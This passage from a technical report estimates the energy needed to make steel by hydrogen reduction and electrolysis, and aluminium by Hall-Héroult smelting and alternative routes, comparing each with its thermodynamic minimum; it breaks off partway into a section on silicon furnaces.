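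Melting sponge iron in an arc furnace takes 2.1 to 2.8 GJ per tonne, if it behaves like the scrap in the previous section. Rock and leftover oxide raise this figure. Charging the iron while it is still at 800 °C saves up to 0.5 GJ per tonne, which is a good reason to put the reduction furnace and the arc furnace on one site.

The pellets also take energy. At 67% iron, a tonne of iron needs 1.49 tonnes of pellets, which take about 2.4 GJ to make. Adding everything up gives:

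| Step | GJ per tonne of iron |
|---|---|
| Making pellets | 2.4 |
| Making hydrogen | 10.2 |
| Heating the gas, without heat recovery | 2.3 |
| Compressors and other equipment | 0.4 |
| Melting | 2.5 |
| Total | 17.8 |

Recovering all the heat in the outgoing gas and charging the iron hot would lower the total to about 16.4 GJ. With the heat demand in *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* and the least efficient electrolyzers, the total would be about 22 GJ. The blast furnace route takes 20.5 GJ, so hydrogen probably saves some energy, but the range is too wide to be sure.

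The larger change is in the kind of energy, since about 15.4 GJ of the total, or 4.3 MWh per tonne, is electricity. If coal power stations generated this electricity, the route would burn around 41 GJ of fuel per tonne of steel, twice as much as a blast furnace. Solar panels would avoid the losses from converting fuel to electricity.

### Ore quality

Rock in the ore passes through the shaft unchanged and becomes slag in the melting furnace, taking some iron with it. Gosens, Rahbari and colleagues say in *Intermediate Product Exports for Australia-China Green Steel* (2025) that the arc furnace route needs ore with more than 65% iron, and typically 67%. Many ores from the Pilbara, Australia's main iron region, cannot reach that level. Chevrier agrees that the limit comes from the melting step and says the shaft can handle much lower grades.

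One solution is an electric smelting furnace, which melts the sponge iron and separates the slag before a converter makes the steel. The mining company Fortescue produced its first hot metal from such a furnace in Western Australia in September 2026 (Mishra, 2026, *Fortescue produces first hot metal at Christmas Creek project*). Such furnaces make more ore usable, but melting the additional slag takes energy.

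Other developers want to avoid pellets. HyIron has completed a pilot project that reduces loose, fine ore with hydrogen. It signed a memorandum with Mercedes-Benz in November 2026 to continue testing (Silva 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and HyIron advance hydrogen-based steel production following successful pilot project*). If the process works at scale, it could save most of the 2.4 GJ that pellets take.

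### Hydrogen plants in 2026

The most extensive results come from HYBRIT, a venture of the Swedish steelmaker SSAB, the mining company LKAB and the power company Vattenfall. HYBRIT's *Fossil-free steel production ready for industrialisation* (2024) covers a pilot project that ran from 2018 to 2024. The pilot's shaft furnace produced more than 5,000 tonnes of sponge iron and ran on pure hydrogen for three-quarters of its operating time. Hydrogen reduced 98 to 99% of the iron to metal, compared with 93 to 96% in Midrex's natural gas plants. In the melting trials, a 10-tonne arc furnace made over 1,000 tonnes of steel.

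HYBRIT says its process matches or beats industry standards for energy efficiency, but the summary doesn't include energy use per tonne of iron. It lists the electrolyzers' rating as 910 cubic meters of hydrogen an hour from about 4.5 MW, which works out to 55 kWh per kilogram, the upper end of the range used above.

HYBRIT also stored hydrogen in a steel-lined rock cavern. Storage doesn't save energy, but it lets electrolyzers run when power is cheap. According to Vattenfall's *HYBRIT*, this could cut the variable cost of making hydrogen by up to 40%.

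Stegra, another Swedish company, is building a much larger plant in Boden. Chevrier lists its capacity as 2.1 million tonnes of hydrogen-reduced iron a year, and the company's target for the first phase is 2.5 million tonnes of steel. At the energy use calculated above, the plant would need about 1 GW of electricity around the clock.

Stegra's plant is still under construction and short of money. The company completed a €1.4 billion financing round in June 2026, but by the end of September it had found that finishing the plant would cost significantly more than it had assumed. The owners blame inflation and the cost of speeding work up again after a slowdown (Haas, 2026, *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo*). Unnamed sources put the shortfall at about 20 billion kronor, according to the Swedish news report *Källor* (Dagens PS, 2026). The government's financial advisers began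 reviewing the company on November 27 (Silva, 2026, *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*).

Thyssenkrupp is building a €3 billion direct reduction plant in Duisburg, Germany. Public money covers two-thirds of the cost on condition that the plant runs on green hydrogen. Colliander (2026), in *Miljardsmäll för grönt stål*, reports that the company was renegotiating these terms in August 2026 because using green hydrogen had become unrealistic. The plant could also run on natural gas, which on the figures here would use slightly less energy per tonne than hydrogen but would release carbon dioxide.

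### The voltage of an iron cell

An electrolysis cell can split iron oxide without any hydrogen. Iron forms at the negative electrode (the cathode) and oxygen at the positive one (the anode). The lowest possible voltage follows from the Gibbs energy:

E = ΔG ÷ (z × F)

Here z is the number of moles of electrons needed per mole of oxide, and F is the charge of a mole of electrons, 96,485 coulombs. Fe₂O₃ contains two iron atoms that each need three electrons, so z is 6:

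E = 742,200 J ÷ (6 × 96,485 C) = 1.28 V

This is the minimum at room temperature. The charge needed for a kilogram of iron is 3 × 96,485 ÷ 0.05585, or 5.18 million coulombs, so each volt across the cell costs 5.18 MJ per kilogram. Some of the current may produce something other than iron, or the iron may react again before anyone collects it. The share of the current that yields iron is the current efficiency, and the full formula is

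energy (MJ/kg) = 5.18 × voltage ÷ current efficiency

An electrolytic cell running at 1.28 V with 100% current efficiency would use 6.6 MJ per kg of iron, which is the Gibbs energy minimum. A 2 V cell uses 10.4 MJ/kg at 100% current efficiency and 11.5 MJ/kg at 90%.

The formula also allows a direct comparison with hydrogen. Making the hydrogen for a kilogram of iron takes the same charge as making the iron in an electrolytic cell, since each iron atom needs one and a half hydrogen molecules and each molecule takes two electrons. An electrolyzer that uses 50 to 55 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen therefore uses as much electricity per kilogram of iron as an iron cell running at 1.9 to 2.1 V with full current efficiency. But the iron cell needs no shaft furnace, which saves the 2.7 GJ per tonne used to heat and move gas.

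The electricity needed to make iron by electrolysis depends on both the cell's voltage and its current efficiency. *Molten Air* (2013) describes laboratory cells that made iron in molten carbonate at 730 °C. At 1.35 V and full current efficiency, the electricity comes to 7.0 MJ/kg, close to the Gibbs floor. But in one series of tests the current efficiency peaked at just over 50%, which would raise the electricity to about 14 MJ/kg at the same voltage. The electrodes were very close together, so the growing iron may have short-circuited the cell. Both figures exclude the energy for keeping the salt hot, on the assumption that concentrated sunlight would supply it.

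### Molten oxide electrolysis

In molten oxide electrolysis, ore dissolves in a bath of other molten oxides at about 1,600 °C. Liquid iron collects at the bottom, where it serves as part of the cathode, and oxygen bubbles off an anode above. The anode must be inert, meaning that it survives hot oxygen without burning or dissolving, so it cannot be made of carbon.

The process can tolerate some impurities because silica, alumina and lime hold their oxygen more tightly than iron oxide does, so they stay in the bath at the right voltage. These impurities build up as more ore goes in, so operators have to drain some of the bath, and they have to drain more when the ore is poor.

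The minimum voltage for splitting the oxide is lower at 1,600 °C than at room temperature, but the cell also has to heat the iron and oxygen. The reaction enthalpy is 7.4 GJ per tonne of iron, and the liquid iron and hot oxygen carry away another 1.3 GJ and 0.7 GJ, respectively. A cell heated only by its own current therefore needs at least 9.4 GJ per tonne, equivalent to 1.8 V.

*Beyond Tomorrow* (2026), a review of ways to electrify heavy industry, gives a working voltage of around 2.6 V. At that voltage, a cell uses 13.5 GJ per tonne of iron at full current efficiency and 15.0 GJ at 90%. About 4 GJ of the 13.5 GJ escapes as heat through the walls and top of the cell. Larger cells should lose less because they have less surface per tonne of metal produced. The iron is already liquid, so it needs no separate melting step.

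The Massachusetts company Boston Metal has taken this process furthest for steel. In early 2023 it planned to start licensing the technology in 2025, according to Fastmarkets' *Electrolysis could be key to net-zero steel future* (2023). In March 2025 the company announced that an industrial cell with several inert anodes was operating and that a demonstration plant would follow in 2026 (*Molten Oxide Electrolysis technology breakthrough proves scalability for efficient steel decarbonization*, 2025).

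Equipment failed at the company's Brazilian plant on January 30, 2026, and the company missed a milestone on which new funding depended. Gallucci reports in *Green steelmaker Boston Metal to cut jobs following equipment failure* that it laid off 71 people in the United States. The company said that developing the process for steel had become too costly and complex for the capital it had. In May it raised about $75 million to concentrate on other metals; AIST's *Boston Metal to Shift Focus to Critical Metals* (2026) names niobium, tantalum and tin. Niobium sells for about 80 times as much per kilogram as steel, so a small plant can earn money even if its cells are expensive. This shift makes a large steel plant, and the measurements it would provide, less likely in the near future, though it doesn't show that the steel process fails technically.

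### Cells near or below 100 °C

Other developers use water-based cells. Siderwin, a European project led by the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, mixes fine iron oxide into hot, concentrated caustic soda. The particles lose their oxygen at the cathode and form a solid plate of iron, while oxygen forms at a nickel anode. The American company Electra dissolves the ore in acid instead and deposits iron from the solution at about 60 °C.

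These temperatures greatly reduce heat losses and make it easier to find materials for the anode. The main difficulty is that thermodynamics favors hydrogen over iron at the cathode, because splitting water takes at least 1.23 V and splitting iron oxide takes at least 1.28 V. The cells still produce iron because hydrogen forms slowly on an iron surface, but any current that makes hydrogen lowers the current efficiency.

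The choice of liquid affects which ores are suitable. Caustic soda dissolves some of the alumina and silica in the ore, which gradually contaminate the liquid. Acid leaves most of the silica as a solid that can be filtered out, so an acid process may suit poor ores better. Gosens and colleagues mention electrolysis as a technology that could make Australian ore more competitive.

It is also easy to undercount the energy that acid cells use. In the final step, each dissolved iron atom gains only two electrons, so each volt adds 3.5 MJ per kg of iron instead of 5.18. But iron in hematite needs three electrons to become metal, and it gains the first when it is converted to the dissolved form. A figure for the final step alone therefore leaves out a third of the charge.

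These cells produce solid iron, which still has to be melted in an arc furnace. At 2 V and a current efficiency of 90 to 100%, the cell would use 10.4 to 11.5 GJ per tonne, and melting would bring the total to between 12.9 and 14.0 GJ. *Beyond Tomorrow* describes alkaline cells at around 100 °C as still in the research stage, so these figures are assumptions about a future plant.

### Energy from ore to liquid steel

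The table compares the routes from ore to liquid steel, without scrap, rolling or power-station losses. All have the same Gibbs floor of 6.6 GJ per tonne. The figures for the two electrolysis routes leave out grinding and cleaning the ore, so a real plant would use somewhat more energy.

| Route | Preparing ore and coke (GJ/t) | Making iron (GJ/t) | Melting or converter (GJ/t) | Total (GJ/t) | Headroom | Basis |
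|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 6.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 20.5 | 3.1 | Operating plants |
| Natural gas shaft | 2.4 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 16.2 | 2.5 | Operating plants |
| Hydrogen shaft | 2.4 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 2.7 | Electrolyzer ratings and heat balance |
| Molten oxide cell, 2.6 V | – | 13.5–15.0 | – | 13.5–15.0 | 2.0–2.3 | Reported voltage, assumed current efficiency |
| Water-based cell, 2 V | – | 10.4–11.5 | 2.5 | 12.9–14.0 | 2.0–2.1 | Assumed voltage and current efficiency |

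## Aluminum smelting

Aluminum's Gibbs floor is 29.3 MJ/kg, more than four times that of iron, and carbon can't pull the oxygen out of alumina at any temperature an ordinary furnace reaches. Smelters therefore split alumina with an electric current, whereas ironmaking gets almost all its energy from coal. Every commercial smelter uses the process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult invented independently in 1886. A refinery supplies the smelter with alumina made from bauxite, and a carbon plant supplies the anodes.

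### From bauxite to alumina

A kilogram of aluminum takes 5.1 kg of bauxite, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007). Mining that much bauxite uses only 1.2 MJ, because most bauxite is soft and lies near the surface.

Refineries extract the alumina by the Bayer process, which dates from 1888. They dissolve ground bauxite under pressure in caustic soda at 180 to 250 °C and filter out the red mud, which contains the iron, titanium and silica. Then they cool the liquid and add seed crystals to make aluminum hydroxide settle out. Finally, they bake the hydroxide at 980 to 1,300 °C to drive off its water.

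Dissolving the hydroxide and precipitating it again are opposite reactions, so in theory only the baking needs energy. The minimum, calculated earlier, is about 0.3 MJ per kilogram of aluminum. AL Circle's *Alumina refining fuel consumption hit 1 million TJ in 2024* reports that the world's refineries burned 1,188,250 TJ of fuel to make 138.59 million tonnes of alumina, or 8.6 GJ per tonne. Smelters need 1.93 kg of alumina for each kilogram of aluminum, including small losses, so refining takes 16.5 MJ per kilogram of metal, more than 50 times the minimum.

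The 2.3 MWh per tonne in *The Potential Role of a Hydrogen Network in Europe* is almost certainly per tonne of alumina, since the world average is 2.4 MWh per tonne of alumina. If the study added this figure directly to the energy for a tonne of metal, its total of 55 MJ/kg for the whole route is about 8 MJ/kg too low.

Much of the excess goes into heating and evaporating water. Baking the hydroxide absorbs 3.4 MJ per kilogram of aluminum if its water leaves the kiln as vapor, even if all other heat is recovered. The refinery also has to heat and cool a large volume of caustic liquid and evaporate the water used for washing the mud.

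Energy use also depends on the ore. Gibbsite, one of the minerals in bauxite, dissolves above 100 °C, while boehmite and diaspore need more than 200 °C. Silica reacts with the soda and carries some of the aluminum into the mud. In 1985, refineries used 2 to 9 kWh per kilogram of alumina. The American average in 1995 was 3.76 kWh, over 50% more than the world average today.

### Making the anodes

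Carbon plants mix petroleum coke, ground-up used anodes and pitch, press the mixture into new anodes that weigh up to 1,250 kg, and bake them for several weeks at up to about 1,250 °C. This takes 2.4 MJ per kilogram of aluminum. Only about 30% of the heat in the ovens goes into the anodes. Vapors from the pitch could in theory supply all of the heat, but in practice they supply 46%.

The carbon itself contains far more energy. The cell reaction needs 0.33 kg of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, but smelters use about 0.45 kg. Some of the extra carbon burns in air at the hot surface of the anode, and some crumbles into the bath as dust. Burning 0.45 kg of carbon would release 14.7 MJ, so the anodes account for 17.1 MJ in all.

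### Inside the cell

A Hall-Héroult cell, also called a pot, is a shallow steel box lined with insulation and carbon. A typical one is 9 to 12 meters long, and the largest are about 20. Pure alumina melts only above 2,000 °C, but it dissolves in molten cryolite, a sodium aluminum fluoride, at about 960 °C. The cell works as follows:

1. Feeders break the crust on top of the bath about once a minute and drop in a small dose of alumina, which dissolves.
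2. Current enters through carbon anodes that hang in the bath. At their lower surface, oxygen from the alumina combines with the carbon and leaves as carbon dioxide.
3. The current crosses 3 to 6 cm of bath to a pool of molten aluminum on the floor of the cell. The pool serves as the cathode, and new aluminum forms on its surface.
4. Steel bars under the carbon floor collect the current, and heavy conductors called busbars carry it to the next cell.
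5. Workers siphon off aluminum from time to time. They also lower the anodes as these burn away, and replace them about every four weeks.

The overall reaction is

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

A smelter connects 150 or more cells in series, so the same current passes through all of them. The largest cells run at more than 500,000 amperes and each make about 4 tonnes of aluminum a day.

### The energy law of the cell

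As with iron, the charge needed follows from the number of electrons. Each aluminum atom takes three, so a kilogram needs 3 × 96,485 ÷ 0.02698, or 10.7 million coulombs. That equals 2,980 ampere-hours, so the electricity for a kilogram of aluminum is

energy (kWh/kg) = 2.98 × voltage ÷ current efficiency

A cell at 4.2 V with a current efficiency of 94% uses 2.98 × 4.2 ÷ 0.94 = 13.3 kWh/kg. Each volt adds about twice as much energy per kilogram of metal as in an iron cell, because an aluminum atom weighs about half as much as an iron atom.

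Current efficiency falls below 100% mainly because a little aluminum dissolves in the bath and reacts with carbon dioxide to form alumina again. The first commercial cells reached 75 to 78%, and the best now exceed 96%. Going from 94% to 100% would save only 0.8 kWh/kg, so most of the remaining possible savings would come from lowering the cell voltage.

The table shows a typical split for a 4.2 V cell. The values vary from one design to another.

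| Where the voltage goes | Volts | kWh/kg at 94% current efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition of alumina, with carbon | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Overvoltage at the electrodes | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Resistance of the bath, with gas bubbles | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Anodes | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Carbon floor and steel bars | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Busbars between cells | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total (before rounding) | 4.2 | 13.3 |

The Gibbs energy of the smelting reaction sets the minimum cell voltage, called the decomposition voltage. At room temperature it is 1.7 V, or 18.4 MJ of electricity per kilogram of aluminum. At 960 °C it falls to 1.2 V because heat can supply more of the energy.

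The overvoltage is mostly at the anode, where oxygen has to combine with carbon quickly enough to keep up with the current.

The bath has the largest voltage drop, equal to the current density times the bath's resistivity times the gap between anode and metal. At 0.8 amperes per square centimeter, a resistivity of 0.45 ohm-centimeters and a gap of 4 cm, the drop is 1.4 V. Carbon dioxide bubbles under the anode block part of the current's path and add roughly 0.2 V.

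### Why published minimums differ

Papers on smelting often give a minimum of about 6.3 kWh/kg. This is below the Gibbs floor of 8.1 kWh/kg because it counts only electricity, not the energy from the carbon anode. The 6.3 figure also includes heat that the Gibbs floor omits.

The U.S. Department of Energy's figures show how the two calculations fit together. They are in kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminum:

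| What the energy is for | With a carbon anode (electricity only) | Without carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum work to split the oxide | 5.11 | 8.16 |
| Additional heat that the reaction absorbs | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Heating and melting the aluminum | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Heat in the gas, if it leaves at 960 °C | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Total | 6.16 | 9.30 |

The difference in the first row is 3.05 kWh, the Gibbs energy from burning a third of a kilogram of carbon. A similar calculation in *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* gives 6.34 kWh/kg for the carbon cell.

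That minimum is equivalent to 2.1 V, although the decomposition voltage is 1.2 V. The other 0.9 V supplies heat that the reaction absorbs or that leaves with the products. Some of the heat from the bath's resistance is therefore useful, and even a perfectly insulated cell would need 2.1 V.

A cell that uses 13.3 kWh of electricity per kg of aluminum uses 2.1 times the electricity-only minimum. With the energy from carbon included, the cell uses 62.6 MJ/kg, which is also 2.1 times the Gibbs minimum of 8.1 kWh/kg. Dividing 13.3 by 8.1 gives 1.6, which makes the cell look much more efficient than it is, because only the 8.1 includes the energy from carbon.

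### Why cells have to lose heat

Even without heat loss, real cells need more than 6.34 kWh/kg. With a current efficiency of 89.5% and half a kilogram of carbon consumed per kilogram of aluminum, the process requires 7.05 kWh/kg. A cell that uses 13.3 kWh/kg loses the other 6.2 kWh/kg, nearly half of its input, as heat.

A smelting cell needs cold side walls, which limits how much insulation it can have. Molten cryolite and sodium attack the carbon and silicon carbide bricks that line the sides, so smelters let enough heat through the wall for a protective layer of bath, called the ledge, to freeze onto the bricks. Keeping the ledge frozen means removing 9 to 14 kW through every square meter of wall, which leaves the outside of the steel shell at 350 to 500 °C. If engineers add insulation without reducing the heat produced in the bath, the ledge melts, and the wall can fail within a working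 day.

The ledge also keeps the temperature steady. When the cell produces more heat, part of the ledge melts, and the thinner layer lets more heat out. When the cell produces less, the ledge thickens and holds heat in.

The sides of the cell account for 30 to 40% of its heat loss and the top for 47 to 55%. A crust of alumina and crushed bath covers the top and keeps air away from the anodes, which are above 600 °C and would otherwise burn. A thicker cover should reduce the loss, but it also traps heat inside the crust. Parts of the crust begin to melt at around 700 °C, which opens holes, and the cell can then lose more heat than it did with a thinner cover.

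The range of workable conditions is narrow. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* includes simulations of a 360,000-ampere cell under five sets of conditions. In the coolest case, the bath was less than 5 °C above its freezing point, too cold for alumina to dissolve reliably. In the hottest case, the ledge disappeared. Only two cases, with the bath at 7.6 and 10 °C above its freezing point, might have worked, and both needed a thinner cover on top.

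Smelters are hard to run on solar power because they need electricity through the night. A cell freezes solid if it loses current for too long. After an emergency shutdown in 2026 at its Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi, Emirates Global Aluminium had restored only a quarter of the cells by late August (Mishra, 2026, *EGA achieves 25% restoration of reduction cells at Al Taweelah smelter*).

### What smelters use today

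The first commercial cells used more than 40 kWh per kilogram of aluminum. By 1948 a typical cell used 18.5 to 19 kWh/kg, and by 1999 it used 12.9 to 13.5 kWh/kg. Progress has been slower since, because larger cells and better control had already removed most of the avoidable losses.

Smelters report energy use in two ways, both defined in the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*. The DC figure covers the direct current that the cells consume. The AC figure also includes losses in converting the grid's alternating current to direct current, and the energy used by pollution control and other equipment. Neither figure includes the carbon plant or casting.

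The Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro (2018) put the world average electricity use at 14.1 kWh/kg and its own at 13.8. The world figure is probably on the AC basis, since it would otherwise be well above the figures for typical modern cells. *Aluminium electrolysis*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives a range of 12 to 15 kWh/kg.

Among the best plants, the Alouette smelter in Canada reached 12.6 to 12.7 kWh/kg by narrowing the gap under its anodes while raising the current. Several Chinese smelters reached 12.8 kWh/kg with large anodes and low current density. Hydro's pilot line at Karmøy, Norway, averaged 12.27 kWh/kg in its performance test, according to AL Circle's *Hydro's Karmøy Technology Pilot for primary aluminium successfully verified*. At a current efficiency of 95%, that corresponds to a cell voltage of 3.9 V. Twelve experimental cells on the same line had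 a target of 11.5 to 11.8 kWh/kg, according to Hydro's *Ground breaking technology*.

Small differences between such records may only reflect differences in how plants measure voltage. For example, if a cell uses 13,100 kWh per tonne, leaving out 0.1 V of busbar losses would lower the reported figure to about 12,800, by the energy law above. A fair figure includes these losses, because the smelter pays for that electricity too.

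### The whole route

Adding the refinery and the anodes to the smelter gives the following total, with the older world average for electricity:

| Step | MJ per kg of aluminum |
|---|---|
| Mining bauxite | 1.2 |
| Refining alumina | 16.5 |
| Baking anodes | 2.4 |
| Carbon in the anodes | 14.7 |
| Electricity for smelting | 50.8 |
| Total | 85.6 |

The headroom from bauxite to metal is 2.9, slightly less than for steel from a blast furnace. For smelting alone, it is 2.2, counting the carbon used but not the baking of the anodes.

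The World Economic Forum gives a lower total of around 70 GJ per tonne, probably because it leaves out the carbon in the anodes. Without that carbon, the steps above come to 70.9 GJ. Recycling aluminum takes about 5% as much energy as making it from ore.

### Smaller gaps and wetted cathodes

Each centimeter of bath between the anode and the metal adds about 0.36 V to the cell voltage, or 1.1 kWh/kg of aluminum. Smelters keep the gap wide because the current's magnetic field pushes on the liquid metal and raises waves, and a wave that touches an anode short-circuits part of the cell.

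A thinner layer of metal would move less, so the anode could be closer to it. Aluminum doesn't spread on carbon, so a conventional cell needs a deep pool to cover the floor. On a surface that aluminum wets, such as titanium diboride, a thin film is enough, and the rest can drain into a channel. Halving a 4 cm gap between the anode and the metal would save about 2.3 kWh/kg.

Developers have worked on drained cells for more than 20 years, but the wettable materials corrode. Chinese smelters tried a simpler version, with ridges on a carbon floor to reduce movement in the molten metal. Tools for cleaning the cavity broke the ridges, and lumps of crust and undissolved alumina blocked the channels. In long tests on working lines, flat floors with better insulation outperformed ridged ones.

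Even with a perfect cathode, narrowing the gap between the electrodes would freeze the bath unless the walls and crust also lost less heat, because a narrower gap produces less heat. Some large Chinese cells could already run with a smaller gap, but they need the heat that the current gap produces.

*Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* proposes running cells at a lower current and with less heat loss. Its example cell runs at 290,000 amperes instead of 390,000, with the same gap between anode and cathode. The lower current reduces every resistive voltage, so the cell needs only 3.38 V, or about 11 kWh/kg at a current efficiency of 91%. Heat loss has to fall from 684 to 410 kW. Heat exchangers on the side walls have achieved such a reduction in the laboratory, but when the paper was written nobody had tried to do the same at the top of the cell.

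At the slower, energy-saving rate, each cell makes a quarter less aluminum. A company that borrows to buy its cells would usually prefer the higher output. Slower cells make more sense if energy is scarce and cells are cheap, but the energy needed to build the extra cells must be subtracted from the energy saved.

### Inert anodes

With an inert anode, an aluminum cell releases oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, but it gives up the energy that carbon supplies. Forming a mole of carbon dioxide yields 394.4 kJ of Gibbs energy and involves four moles of electrons, so the minimum voltage rises by

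394,400 J ÷ (4 × 96,485 C) = 1.02 V

Replacing carbon anodes with inert ones raises the minimum cell voltage at 960 °C from 1.2 V to 2.2 V. If nothing else changed, a cell that runs at 4.2 V would need 5.2 V and use 16.5 kWh/kg, 24% more electricity than now. Total energy use would still fall, from 65 to about 59 MJ/kg, because the smelter would no longer bake or burn carbon. The 59 MJ/kg excludes the energy to make the inert anodes.

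Better cell designs could save some of the electricity. Oxygen forms with a lower overvoltage on a good inert anode than carbon dioxide does on carbon. An anode that keeps its shape can also sit closer to the cathode, and designers can stand the electrodes upright to fit more of them into a cell. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* suggests that such cells might use less than 11 kWh/kg. That looks very ambitious because the minimum without carbon is 9.3 kWh/kg, including the heat carried away by the oxygen. Only 1.7 kWh/kg could escape as other heat, compared with about 6 today. With so little heat loss, the cell would need walls that survive without a thick ledge of frozen electrolyte.

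The main obstacle has been the anode material, which must conduct electricity and resist both hot oxygen and molten fluoride. Any anode material that dissolves contaminates the aluminum.

ELYSIS, a joint venture of Alcoa and Rio Tinto, has developed inert anodes furthest. It made aluminum in a 100,000-ampere cell in November 2021, according to CIM Magazine's *ELYSIS achieves commercial size cell milestone*. The technology was due to go on sale in 2024, according to ELYSIS's *Carbon free aluminium smelting a step closer*. The first 450,000-ampere cell, the size of a modern commercial cell, was also due to start in 2024, according to Fastmarkets' *Rio Tinto to install zero-carbon smelting technology ELYSIS at demonstration plant*. The cell started in November 2025 at Rio Tinto's smelter in Alma, Quebec.

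In its announcement of the start, ELYSIS (2025) emphasized the absence of direct carbon emissions and listed safety, cost and productivity as potential benefits, but did not list lower electricity use. CRU Group's *Innovation drives progress in low carbon aluminium production* (2026) describes such technologies as nearing demonstration at commercial scale.

### Carbothermic reduction

Carbon can reduce alumina without electrolysis if the furnace is hot enough:

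Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 2 Al + 3 CO

Based on standard enthalpies and entropies, this reaction becomes favorable at about 2,040 °C. It absorbs 6.9 kWh per kilogram of aluminum at room temperature, and heating the metal and gas to 2,040 °C takes another 1.8 kWh. An electric furnace with no heat losses would therefore use 8.7 kWh/kg, about a third less than a smelting cell uses now. A furnace also produces much more aluminum in the same space, because the reaction occurs throughout its volume, not just at the surface of an electrode.

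The process saves electricity partly by using more carbon. The reaction needs 0.67 kg of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, twice the minimum for a Hall-Héroult cell, and that carbon has a heat of combustion of 21.9 MJ. Electricity and carbon together come to 53 MJ per kilogram of aluminum. Burning the carbon monoxide produced could return up to 15.7 MJ of that as heat, so the process makes most sense next to a plant that needs fuel, such as an alumina refinery.

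Chemical problems have so far kept the process out of commercial use. At these temperatures, some of the aluminum leaves the furnace as metal vapor or as the gaseous suboxide Al₂O. As the gas cools, the vapor reacts with carbon monoxide to form alumina and carbon again. The remaining liquid aluminum is contaminated with aluminum carbide. Recovering the vapor and removing the carbide take extra equipment and energy, and few lining materials can withstand the heat.

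### Aluminum from chloride

Aluminum chloride is easier to split than alumina. A plant can make it by heating alumina with carbon and chlorine, then electrolyze it to get aluminum and recover the chlorine:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C + 6 Cl₂ → 4 AlCl₃ + 3 CO₂

2 AlCl₃ → 2 Al + 3 Cl₂

The second step, electrolysis of aluminum chloride, needs at least 6.5 kWh per kg of aluminum at room temperature. This is less than the minimum Gibbs energy for splitting alumina because carbon has already removed the oxygen. Chloride cells don't consume their anodes, and they run cooler than cryolite cells, which makes heat losses easier to control.

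Hydro is developing a version called HalZero that keeps both the chlorine and the carbon in closed loops and releases only oxygen. Recycling the carbon removes the energy advantage, because turning carbon dioxide back into carbon takes at least 3.0 kWh per kilogram of aluminum and raises the minimum to 9.5 kWh. That is 1.4 kWh above the Gibbs floor, because the chlorination step releases heat that the plant can only partly recover. Hydro expects an industrial plant to use about as much electricity as current technology.

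The process is also at an early stage. Hydro had aimed to make its first aluminum this way by 2025 and to reach industrial-scale pilot volumes by 2030. Uko reported in *'Zero-emission' aluminum production switches up the chemical equation* (November 2026) that researchers had produced aluminum with it. Aluminum chloride reacts with moisture, so every part of the plant has to stay dry, and hot chlorine corrodes most metals. HalZero needs new plants, whereas some inert anode designs may fit into existing smelters.

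### How low the whole route could go

*Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities in U.S. Aluminum Manufacturing* (Das, Dollinger and colleagues, 2017) covers aluminum for structural uses such as car bodies. It estimates that the best existing technology would cut energy use by 26% and that technology under development would save another 23% of the original total. Electrolysis accounts for 43% of the first saving and 55% of the second, while alumina refining accounts for 23% and 33%. These figures exclude the energy in raw materials, such as the carbon in the anodes.

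A more cautious estimate assumes that the cells described above reach 11 kWh/kg with carbon anodes, and that rectifiers and other equipment use another 0.5 kWh/kg. It also assumes that refineries save a quarter of their energy, the cut envisaged by 2020 in a roadmap for the global alumina industry. The whole route would then take 72 MJ/kg instead of 86, and the headroom would fall from 2.9 to about 2.5. Nearly a quarter of the remaining energy would be in the anodes. Inert anodes could remove that part but would use more electricity.

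## Silicon from quartz

Silicon has the highest Gibbs floor of the three elements, 30.5 MJ/kg. Unlike aluminum, it doesn't need electrolysis, because carbon can remove the oxygen from quartz at around 2,000 °C, which an electric arc easily reaches. Natural quartz is usually more than 99% silicon dioxide, so silicon plants don't need a refining step like the one that produces alumina.

The product, metallurgical-grade silicon, is at least 98% pure. Most of it goes into alloys. Solar cells and chips need much purer silicon.

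### Inside the furnace

Silicon plants use submerged-arc furnaces. A large one is a steel pot more than 10 meters across, filled 3 to 4 meters deep with quartz lumps, coal, coke, charcoal and wood chips. Three carbon electrodes, each about 1.5 meters thick, reach down into this mixture and carry 50,000 to 100,000 amperes. An arc burns in a cavity that forms around the tip of each electrode.

The overall reaction is

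SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

*The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* explains that a furnace has to make silicon carbide (SiC) and silicon in separate places. If quartz and carbon were simply heated together, the new silicon would react with the remaining carbon to form SiC. Voldsund, Wegge and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot-Scale Silicon Production Using SiC as Reduction Material*, describe two zones.

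In the upper zone, at about 1,700 °C, carbon meets silicon monoxide (SiO), a gas that rises from below, and turns into carbide:

SiO + 2 C → SiC + CO

The carbide sinks into the inner zone around the arc, at about 2,000 °C. There, molten quartz reacts with some of the silicon to form more silicon monoxide, and part of this gas reacts with the carbide:

SiO₂ + Si → 2 SiO

SiO + SiC → 2 Si + CO

The net result in the inner zone is

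SiO₂ + SiC → Si + SiO + CO

Liquid silicon runs out through a hole near the bottom of the furnace. For each silicon atom the inner zone produces, one molecule of silicon monoxide rises into the upper zone. If the upper zone caught none of it, the furnace would lose a large part of its silicon.

### Silicon monoxide and silica fume

Besides reacting with carbon, silicon monoxide can condense in the upper zone:

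2 SiO → SiO₂ + Si

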